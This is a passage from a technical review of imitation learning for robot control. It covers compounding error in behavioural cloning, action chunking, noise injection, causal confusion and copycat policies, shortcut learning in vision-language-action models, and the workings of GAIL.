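| Next $x$ | $1.4x + 0.6y + u$ | $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + v$ | $0.2y + v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.4x - 0.6y$ | $0.9x - 0.6y$ |
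| Expert's $v$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Both systems return to zero without control input. Under either expert, $x$ becomes 0 and $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its value after one step. If all demonstrations start with $x = 0$, then $x$ stays at 0, both experts play $u = -0.6y$ and $v = 0$, and the recordings from A and B are identical.

A linear learner that copies these actions plays $u = ax - 0.6y$, where the data contain no information about $a$. Each step then multiplies a deviation in $x$ by $1.4 + a$ in system A and by $a - 0.9$ in system B. System A is stable only if $a$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and system B only if $a$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value of $a$ stabilizes both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, lets the deviation grow by 15% at each step in both systems.

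Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. In system A, the $y$ coordinate normally pulls $x$ back towards zero. The recorded action $-0.6y$ cancels that pull, and the part of the expert's policy that replaces the pull never appears in the data.

The full construction also produces the first small deviation. Half of the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows an unknown curve. The learner estimates this curve with a slight error, so it arrives with a small non-zero $x$ instead of the expert's $x = 0$.

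### Why other offline methods do not escape

This argument applies however the learner chooses its policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimises it, cannot determine $a$ because it starts from the same recordings. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded transitions and their rewards, cannot determine $a$ either. The bound holds for one fixed cost function across the whole family, so knowing the cost does not help a learner identify which system it is in.

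The result does not cover inverse methods that run their policy in the environment, because a single run with $x \neq 0$ would distinguish A from B. Recordings of less expert behaviour could also contain such runs, but Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much of that data offline reinforcement learning would need. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

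### Unstable systems and well-spread data

When the system may be unstable on its own, the lower bound no longer needs any restriction on the policy. For every offline method, including those whose policies jump, randomise or remember the past, there is a task with an excess cost of at least

$$c\,\min\{2^{H}\epsilon_n,\ 1\},$$

even though the expert keeps the system stable. The errors can double at every step. The construction needs more state variables as the horizon grows, about 43 for 100 steps.

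In low dimensions, an unusual policy can still succeed. Suppose the only unknown is whether a deviation is multiplied by $1.5$ or by $-1.5$ at each step. A policy that alternates between $u = -1.5x$ and $u = 1.5x$ brings the state to zero within two steps in either case. This policy is not simple, because its action depends on time as well as state.

Better data can also prevent exponential growth. The excess cost of plain behavioural cloning grows only linearly with $H$ if the expert's states after the first step are spread out with a smooth probability density, both policies are smooth and deterministic, and the training error is small enough. The expert has to keep the system stable, but the system may be unstable on its own. In the two-system example, a learner could tell from even a small scatter in $x$ whether the expert reacts with $-1.4x$ or with $0.9x$, but there is no scatter if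 a skilled expert always ends up exactly at $x = 0$.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a version of their stable construction. When they trained a plain network with squared error, its validation loss fell but its rollouts got worse. Random actions did better over time than any learned policy, because the system recovers from them by itself. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the plain network, and better still when they executed several actions at a time. The task was built to be hard, so these results confirm the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

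*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) finds similar growth when controlling a model plasma, in which charged particles move in the electric field they create. When the controller receives only part of the state, the error of behavioural cloning can grow exponentially. Low error on the states the learner itself reaches, which DAgger aims for, guarantees that error grows at most polynomially over a long period.

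### Executing actions without feedback

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics engineers already use. The first is action chunking. The policy predicts the next several actions from one state, and the robot carries them out without observing the states in between. The policy then predicts the next chunk from the new state.

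Less feedback can help because the wrong feedback can destabilize a system that is stable on its own. Suppose the system is $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + u_t$ and the learner plays $u_t = 0.3x_t$. This policy would work well if the coefficient were $-0.8$, since it would give $x_{t+1} = -0.5x_t$. In the real system it gives $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t$, so the deviation grows exponentially.

If the learner plans two actions at a time with its wrong model, the first action is still $0.3x$. The model then predicts a state of $-0.5x$, so the second action is $0.3 \times (-0.5x) = -0.15x$. The real state moves from $x$ to $1.1x$ and then to $0.8 \times 1.1x - 0.15x = 0.73x$. The deviation now shrinks by 27% every two steps, because the policy has fewer chances to react wrongly and the stable system reduces the deviation on its own.

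Zhang and colleagues proved a general version. They assume that the system is open-loop stable and that the policy computes its chunks from a model that it keeps stable, even if that model is wrong. Once the chunks are long enough, the total squared error of a rollout is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The robot must execute the chunks, because predicting ten actions and using only the first does not give this bound.

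One test of action chunking used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The demonstrations came from a deterministic program with access to the full state. Executing a few more actions per chunk raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict longer sequences made less difference. Very long chunks lowered success again. In this task the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, so the system the policy controls is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt performance there.

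### Adding noise while the expert acts

The second remedy is to add a random disturbance to each action the expert chooses during some demonstrations, but record the action the expert intended. The disturbance moves the system off its usual path, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back.

If each steering correction on the sloping road carries a random disturbance between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, the car's position under the expert varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. On recordings of this disturbed driving, the flawed imitator's typical action error is 0.12, about 200 times its largest error on the undisturbed recordings, so training will correct it.

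Zhang and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of half clean and half disturbed demonstrations limits the rollout error to about $H/\sigma^2$ times the error on the mixture, where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance. The dynamics and policies must be smooth, and the expert must keep the system stable, but the system may be unstable on its own. Plain random noise is enough because it pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most corrective examples.

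Clean runs also matter because a learner trained only on disturbed runs may rarely see the states on the expert's normal path, so its error may not vanish however well it fits the data. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one is even worse, and Zhang and colleagues found it catastrophic on HalfCheetah.

Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger and DART, which both collect data over several rounds. Like noise injection, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), a 2017 method, disturbs the expert, but it shapes the noise to resemble the learner's current errors. They tested the methods on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot that can fall over. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each run had 300 steps. All methods used the same number of demonstrations, which DAgger and DART collected in five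 equal rounds. For each setting, they trained five models and evaluated them on 100 runs.

On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise clearly outperformed plain behavioural cloning and did about as well as DAgger and DART. The strongest setting changed each component of the action by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. DAgger did worse there because its early policies reached poor states, and DART did worse because its noise was too aggressive.

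These results weaken the case for repeated expert queries, but they come from only two simulated bodies. Engineers also have to find a suitable noise level, and Zhang and colleagues tried several for each task. Random pushes are easier for a program to handle than for a person guiding a delicate robot hand. The method also doesn't help with finished recordings, because somebody has to add the noise while the expert is acting.

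### Is the stability assumption true of robots?

Chunking protects a policy only where the system absorbs small errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured how often this happens in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each chosen state, Goyal added an error about the size of a trained policy's typical prediction error to one action, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. Most states gave no clear result, because the difference between the original and altered runs changed too little or too erratically over the next steps. Among the rest, the difference grew more often than it shrank. Where it grew, letting the policy replan at every step rarely made it shrink instead.

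But the growth was usually slow. In demonstrations of three of the tasks, the median rate was between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, which enlarges a deviation by 24–50% over 24 steps, while the imitator on the sloping road would enlarge it almost tenfold. Stability therefore cannot fully explain why chunking helps robots, and compounding error may be a smaller problem in these tasks than the worst-case theorems suggest.

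Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, looked for other explanations on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that a person's action was easier to predict from the image ten steps earlier than from the current one, probably because people react with a delay. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an old image, did as well as chunking or better, so the benefit did not require making fewer decisions. Acting on older observations also reduced compounding error. In other tasks delay alone was not enough, and chunking gained further from combining predictions made at different delays, an effect similar to averaging several models.

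### The 2026 study of open-loop execution

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) directly tested compounding error against a rival explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. A person's next action often depends on the past, for example on how long they have paused. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, so they lack this information. Such a policy can get stuck in a pause, as Cowling's robot arm may have done. Executing a long chunk of actions carries the policy past the ambiguous moment.

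Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting a gear and operating kitchen fittings. Each policy took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, then executed between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames. For each task, they compared human demonstrations with those of an automated expert whose actions depended only on information available to the policy.

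With human demonstrations, success was highest for chunks of intermediate length. With the automated expert, it was highest when the policy took a new observation after every action, and it fell almost steadily as chunks got longer. On the table-leg task, the advantage of longer chunks returned when the automated expert was given hidden plans, pauses of varying length and repeated alignment movements.

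They used the same task to test how much compounding error contributed. If it were the main reason for long chunks, more data or corrections would make short chunks better. With 100 demonstrations from the automated expert, the best policy did execute four actions at a time. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared, and further data made little difference.

The corrective-data test started from policies trained on 200 demonstrations and used HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert should take over. An annotator watched failed rollouts and marked where each went wrong, and the scripted expert then completed the task from that point. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections, separately for each of five chunk lengths. Policies trained on the expert with pauses and hidden plans showed no noticeable shift towards shorter chunks, and those trained on the simpler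 expert showed a slight one. The corrections mainly fixed missed insertions and similar slips, but did not stop the endless realigning because the corrected runs contained the same ambiguous pauses.

This partly explains the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with a deterministic expert that saw the full state. They trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations, the range in which Zeng and colleagues also saw an effect of compounding error. Zeng and colleagues add that the Tool Hang expert succeeded in only about 70% of its attempts. Keeping only the successful attempts can make the recorded actions depend on more than the current state.

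The corrective-data test covered only one task, and a noise-injection trial was inconclusive because the noise also made the expert's intentions harder to infer. The results therefore do not rule out severe compounding error on systems less tolerant of errors, such as HalfCheetah.

Giving the policy more past frames addressed the ambiguity while keeping frequent feedback. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with pauses, policies that received 12–20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success on the table-leg task. The best two-frame policy, which executed six actions at a time, reached 90.6%. The difference was larger on two real-world tasks for a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight plastic bag.

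| Success in 20 trials | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Slip, 2 actions per look | Slip, 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sees 2 frames | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Policy sees 8 frames | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |

With only 20 trials per setting, the margin between the best policies in each row is uncertain. For the pill task, the 95% intervals are 70–97% for the eight-frame policy and 53–89% for the two-frame one. With a longer history of 12 frames, the best success rate fell back to 75% in both tasks.

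## Policies that cannot represent the expert or rely on the wrong cues

The horizon-free guarantee for log loss holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy, and often it can't. A policy that receives a single camera frame cannot copy a driver who remembers the last road sign, and a small network cannot exactly copy a large one. When no policy in the learner's set $\Pi$ equals $\pi_E$, the problem is called misspecified. More demonstrations then cannot reduce the error to zero, and the learner can at best find the policy in $\Pi$ closest to the expert's.

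### The approximation factor

Behavioural cloning may miss that closest policy by a wide margin. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how wide, using the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between the runs of two policies. They ask for which factor $C$ a method can guarantee

$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi_E) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi_E) + \text{(an error that vanishes as } N \text{ grows)}.$$

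With $C = 1$ and enough data, the learner does as well as the best policy it can represent. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, the lost reward is at most of order $\sqrt{C}$ times the best policy's distance $D$. If $C$ grows in proportion to $H$, this bound allows the lost reward to grow with $\sqrt{H}$, however many demonstrations there are.

A small example shows the effect of the horizon. A car has two possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, and 1% of runs take place in fog. The learner can represent only two policies, A and B.

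| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| In fog | Random action at every step | Copies the expert |
| In clear weather | Copies the expert | Random first action, then copies the expert |
| Runs that depart from the expert | 1% | 49.5% |
| Average log loss per run | 6.9 | 0.69 |

Policy A is far better, but behavioural cloning picks B. Log loss adds up over the steps, so a run in which every action is a guess has 1,000 times the loss of a run with one guess, although each run can fail only once. If the runs had fewer than 99 steps, cloning would pick A.

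Rohatgi and colleagues show that the factor for log loss is about $H \log W$, where $W$ is the largest possible ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate policy's. This form of the result requires changing the method slightly, by training on separate parts of the data and choosing among the resulting policies. If a candidate can give probability zero to an action the expert takes, no finite factor holds, because a single recording of that action rules out the candidate even if it is otherwise excellent.

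Replacing log loss with another per-step loss does not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any learner that chooses its policy for step $h$ from the expert's policy up to that step and its own earlier choices. Even if such a learner knows the environment and has unlimited data, there is a task on which the factor multiplying the best policy's squared distance from the expert is at least proportional to $H$. They point out that this squared distance is only $2^{-H}$ in the task they construct, so even $H$ times that amount is tiny. The theorem shows that no better factor is possible in general for such learners, but it gives no example of a large loss.

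The recordings do contain the information needed to choose A. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, compares policies on complete runs. For a run to which policy $\pi$ gives $x$ times the probability that a rival gives it, the score of $\pi$ is

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}},$$

where lower is better. The score always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so a run that goes wrong at every step costs at most 1. The estimator picks the policy whose average score against its toughest rival is lowest. In the example, A scores about 1 against B in fog and $-0.17$ in clear weather, which averages to $-0.16$. B scores $+0.16$ against A, so the estimator picks A. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that its factor is a constant, whatever the horizon.

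The estimator is hard to compute because it has to search over pairs of policies and multiply probabilities over whole runs. For a simple class of models with fixed features, which log loss can fit quickly when the expert is in the class, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method reaches a constant factor, or even one that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. The proof assumes that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard, and it does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. They also give a method for two-action tasks that splits the run into blocks of $k$ steps and reaches a factor of about $H/k$, but the data and computing time it needs rise steeply with $k$.

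### The brake light

A policy can also fit the recordings almost perfectly and still fail because it relies on an input that accompanies the expert's decision but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden learns to brake for pedestrians.

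The recordings barely distinguish the two rules. If a driver brakes once in 1,000 steps and holds the brake for 20 steps, the light rule is wrong only at the first braking step and the first step after braking ends, an error rate of 0.2%. In a rollout, a policy that follows the light rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the policy brakes.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though causal confusion is now the usual name. The typical symptom is a policy that gets worse when given more information. To produce it, they added the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs in five tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached nearly zero error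 on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others' reward, or never matched it. In Pong, they earned less reward than the others despite having lower held-out loss.

A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite, shows the same pattern without a planted cue. Two policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and one also received the car's past positions. That policy predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

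### Finding the true causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues repaired the policies by testing which inputs mattered. They trained one network on randomly masked inputs and told it each time which ones were hidden. A mask is a list $G$ of ones and zeros, so this single network contains a policy for every possible set of causes. With 30 inputs there are about a billion masks. To search them, de Haan and colleagues assumed that each input adds a fixed amount to a mask's score, and repeated three steps:

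1. Draw a mask, favouring inputs that have scored well so far.
2. Run the masked policy and record its total reward for the run.
3. Update each input's score by linear regression on all the runs.

On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes after a few tens of runs, and the reward came close to that of a policy that never saw the previous action. GAIL, which avoids the problem by matching the learner's own runs to the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper and did no better than chance on the Atari games. For the games, a separate network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally describe separate features. The masks then restored the reward on Pong and UpNDown to the level reached with the same compressed images but without the added cue.

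A second version queries the expert on states where the masked policies disagree most. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which used hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, but it was ineffective on the Atari games.

Neither version is fully offline, since one needs runs with a reward and the other needs to query the expert. De Haan and colleagues also tried to identify the causes from the recordings alone, using a standard statistical test of whether an input still predicts the action once the previous step is known. In MountainCar, the position and speed follow exactly from the previous step, so the test found almost no remaining connection for any input, with 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the two true causes and 0.027 bits for the false one. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs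 neither a reward nor expert queries, but does need control over the state in which each run starts. The paper applies it to two simple simulated systems.

### Policies that repeat their last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the previous action is the most common false cue. Even when the previous action is not an explicit input, a policy can often infer it from two successive frames. For example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. In a recording of 100 steps with one such change, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99 times, but a car it controls would never leave the light.

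To test whether policies copy their past actions, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. On all six simulated robots they tested, the actions of policies cloned from two frames were more predictable than the expert's. The prediction error for the cloned policies was about an eighth of the expert's on Hopper and about a fifth on the two-legged Walker2d. Some cloned HalfCheetah policies never started to move, like Cowling's robot arm.

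Their remedy changes what the policy can extract from its inputs. An encoder turns the frames into a list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ computes the action from it. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would do harm, because the previous and current actions are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the current action $a_t$, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding what the two have in common. The training objective is

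$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\; \ell\big(F(e_t), a_t\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t-1}\big) + \lambda\, I(e_t),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $\ell$ is the squared error, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights, and $I$ is an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information that $e_t$ carries.

| Average reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 | 587 |
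| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 | 565 |
| Two frames, adversary and bottleneck | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 | 671 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries (Humanoid: 500,000) | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 | 812 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 | 4,963 |

The method uses only recordings, and it nearly matched DAgger on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck earned a reward of 683, compared with 293 for plain two-frame cloning, although its error on held-out actions was about ten times higher. Anyone choosing between these two policies by held-out error would therefore have picked the one that earned less reward.

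A second frame raised the average reward on five of the six robots, so copying limited the benefit of history without cancelling it. The bottleneck alone produced much of the method's gain, and all of it on HalfCheetah. The method also depends on knowing in advance which cue is false, and Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the policy had to learn from images.

### Experts who know more than the learner

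The learners in these tests were also handicapped by seeing only joint positions, while the experts saw joint velocities and external forces. Two frames are enough to estimate a velocity, but not to determine every force. This may be one reason every learner fell far short of the expert on Humanoid, even after half a million queries.

When a learner lacks information the expert had, its own past actions can become a false cue. Suppose an expert knows which of two drawers contains a key, opens that drawer and searches until the key turns up. A learner without this knowledge opens a drawer at random. If it remembers its own actions, it then keeps searching that drawer, because the first drawer opened in every recording contained the key. It mistakes its random choice for the expert's informed one. More recordings of the same kind strengthen this mistake, whereas an expert who saw the learner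 searching an empty drawer would tell it to try the other one.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that a hidden cause leads to poor performance even with unlimited data. The hidden plans and pauses that Zeng and colleagues gave their automated expert had a similar effect. A longer history helped in that case because it revealed what the expert was doing, but history cannot reveal where the key is before the learner has looked.

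### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal explanation when the learner sees every variable that affects the expert's action, as it does in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Plain cloning would then learn the right rule, given unlimited data covering all states and a policy class that includes the expert's. In their view, the brake-light policy fails because the data contain too few of the moments that matter, or because the learner cannot fit them all. The learner's own actions then make those moments common.

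The two sides differ less in practice than the dispute suggests, since both expect the same policy to fail in the same way, and in both accounts new data from the right states would correct it. Spencer and colleagues' version is more useful for deciding when cloning is enough, because it distinguishes three regimes by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. Let $B$ be the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does.

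| Regime | Expert's policy in $\Pi$? | Ratio $B$ | Shortfall of behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | None with unlimited data |
| Goldilocks | No | Finite | At most the smaller of $B\mu H\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to $H^2\varepsilon$ |

The middle row follows from the recoverability bound. If the learner visits no state more than $B$ times as often as the expert, its error rate $\varepsilon'$ on the states it visits is at most $B\varepsilon$. Substituting this into $\mu H \varepsilon'$ gives $B\mu H\varepsilon$.

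Spencer and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks are in the easy regime, which would explain why elaborate methods seldom beat cloning on them by much. They cloned experts from 25 demonstrations, using large networks and long training. Cloning scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on Hopper, 5,349 against 5,496 on Walker2d, and the maximum of 500 on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. It fell furthest short of the expert on the four-legged Ant, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, and its scores there varied widely between runs.

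They also added the previous action to the inputs, as de Haan and colleagues had done. This made almost no difference on MountainCar and HalfCheetah. The average fell by 17% on Walker2d, to 4,451, and by 13% on Ant, but both differences are within the spread. Stronger training therefore removed most of the reported damage, but the test cannot rule out a smaller effect.

Calling a problem "easy" also assumes unlimited data. With finite data, errors can still grow exponentially, as in the constructions of Simchowitz and colleagues. Good scores with 25 demonstrations on these robots therefore don't show that cloning is safe wherever the learner can represent the expert.

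### Can a simulator repair the middle regime?

Spencer and colleagues claim that in the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace new expert labels. Their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each recorded state relative to the expert, and retrains on the recorded examples, weighted by that ratio. It repeats these steps because the new policy visits different states.

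The traffic light example shows why this could work. The expert spends one step in 100 at a green light with the brake still on, while a copying policy might spend 50 of every 100 there. The recording already contains the correct action for this step, and ALICE uses the simulator to estimate how much weight to give it. Here the step would get 50 times its normal weight, which would raise the copying rule's error from 1% to 50%.

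If the reweighted error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the estimated ratios are off by at most $\gamma$ on average, the shortfall is at most $\mu H(\varepsilon + \gamma)$. The ratio $B$ no longer appears in the bound, but part of the problem remains in $\varepsilon$. A learner that cannot represent the expert may have no policy with a small error on the reweighted examples, and then the bound is weak. Reweighting also cannot add missing states, so it cannot help in the hard regime.

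Spencer and colleagues never tested ALICE. Cloning did so well on their benchmarks that it left no room for improvement, so their experiments support only the claim about easy benchmarks. In an example in their appendix where recovery from a mistake takes several steps, ALICE's error can again grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, while DAgger's grows only in proportion to $H$ and the number of recovery steps. The lower bound of Rohatgi and colleagues also applies to learners that choose a policy for each step in turn, as the basic version of ALICE does, so even a perfect simulator would not remove the factor of $H$ from the distance between whole runs.

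The argument for using a simulator without new labels therefore holds when the expert has visited the learner's states, mistakes are quick to undo, and the learner can act well in the states that receive extra weight. Spencer and colleagues speculate that this situation is common in practice, but they do not measure how common it is.

### Shortcuts in current robot policies

Many robot policies now start from a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. Engineers then train it on demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. These vision-language-action models still take similar shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task of packing a fast-food order. Every training demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one first. When the models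 started with only one burger on the table, they skipped it and moved on to the fries, because they had learned to treat one remaining burger as a sign that the burger step was done.

Other policies largely ignore the instruction and, according to *CofactVLA* (2026), act on prominent objects or familiar layouts instead. *CofactVLA* compares the model's normal computation with one in which the instruction is hidden, and suppresses what the two share. This raised the success rate by 52.3 percentage points on real robots in unfamiliar conditions, so large-scale pre-training had evidently not removed the shortcut.

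More data helps only if it breaks the false connection between the cue and the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes the problem to large robot datasets being combined from many smaller collections, each with little variety and little overlap with the rest. If one laboratory records one task in front of one background, a policy can identify the task from the background, and it still can after training on ten times as many recordings from the same laboratory. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that extra data reduces the problem only when it introduces the relevant variation.

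Even varied data would not stop a policy from relying on the wrong cue in the setting of *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), where a small network learns to correct an existing policy. The network's training target is the operator's action minus the existing policy's action, and the existing policy's action is also one of its inputs. Copying that input reproduces part of the target exactly, so the shortcut is part of the exact solution. The paper also notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind of causal confusion works for another, except for querying the expert, which is laborious.

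Removing an input suspected of misleading the policy can work very well. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removed the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, which had led policies to memorise training trajectories. Average success rose from 0% to 85% when the working height changed and from 6% to 64% when objects moved sideways. The policies also needed actions defined relative to the gripper's position and wide-angle cameras on both wrists, so that the images contained everything the task required. The finding may not generalise, because *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes the evidence on this input as mixed and drawn from studies that used different models, data and test procedures.

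Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copycat test on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with squared error still copied past actions too much. In diffusion policies, however, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the expert, and a longer history still lowered success. Training diffusion policies to predict their past actions as well as future ones raised success on six simulated tasks by more than 60% on average, compared with training on future actions alone. Wen and colleagues had improved their policies by hiding the previous action, so the right correction depends on the type of policy.

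Mark, Liang and colleagues (*BPP*, 2026) found the benefit of that extra objective inconsistent and ran a more demanding test. Their simulated robot had to type a seven-digit code, which requires remembering how many buttons it has pressed. They trained the policy's image encoder to report the true count. This made the count more accurate on held-out expert runs, but in rollouts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The encoder had apparently learned to infer the count in a way that worked on expert histories but not on the policy's own, which contain misses and hesitations that no demonstration shows.

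Longer action chunks reduced the problem. With chunks of 10 actions, the error in reading the count from the policy's internal features was 7.2 times as high in rollouts as in expert runs. With chunks of 50, it was 2.9 times as high. Policies trained on chunks of 50 did better even when they executed only 10 actions at a time, so the length of the prediction itself mattered here.

Mark and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Their method shortens the history by using a vision-language model to pick out the few frames that show relevant events, such as a button press. A diffusion policy receives only these frames and the current image, so a run with three failed attempts looks much like a run with none. On four real-world tasks with a two-armed robot, the success rate was 70% higher than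 with the best alternative. However, a person must know in advance which events are relevant to each task and specify them.

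## Adversarial imitation without access to the environment

Behavioural cloning ignores where the learner's actions lead. Adversarial imitation trains a policy until a second model can no longer distinguish its state-action pairs from the expert's. If the policy drifts from the demonstrations, the second model can detect the unusual pairs, and training can correct the drift. The original method runs the policy in the environment throughout training. Later methods can train without these runs, but lose most of what distinguishes them from cloning.

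### How GAIL works

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, trains two networks. One is the policy $\pi$. The other is the discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, which produces a fresh set of state-action pairs.
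2. The discriminator takes a training step on these pairs and the expert's, to increase $\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$.
3. Each pair from the rollouts earns the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high if the discriminator classifies the pair as the expert's.
4. A reinforcement learning step changes the policy to increase its total discounted reward.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon limited how far the policy can move in one update, because the reward estimates are noisy.

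The best possible discriminator is $D = d_\pi/(d_\pi + d_E)$, which makes the reward $\log(1 + d_E/d_\pi)$. This reward is largest for state-action pairs that the expert produces much more often than the learner. When the two occupancy measures are equal, $D$ is one half everywhere. With this discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, which stays finite even if they do not overlap. Ho and Ermon did not require the policy to match the recorded frequencies exactly, because a finite set of recordings from a large environment lacks most pairs, and an exact match would prevent the policy from ever producing them.

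### Learning to recover from rollouts

The learner in the earlier three-state road example slips from the centre to the edge once in a hundred steps and then goes straight off the road. Its occupancy of the pair (centre, straight) is about 0.50 and the expert's is 1, so the pair earns a reward of about $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Pairs at the edge and off the road earn 0 because the expert never produces them. At the edge, going straight earns no further reward, but turning returns the learner to the centre, where it earns about 1.1 per step for about 100 discounted steps. The policy update therefore trains the learner to turn at the edge, although no demonstration contains that state.

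The demonstrations show only that the expert stays in the centre. The learner tries turning in a rollout and discovers that it leads back to the centre. Ho and Ermon contrast this random exploration with DAgger's expert queries.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed about as many environment steps as training the experts from the true reward.

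### Why GAIL is hard to train

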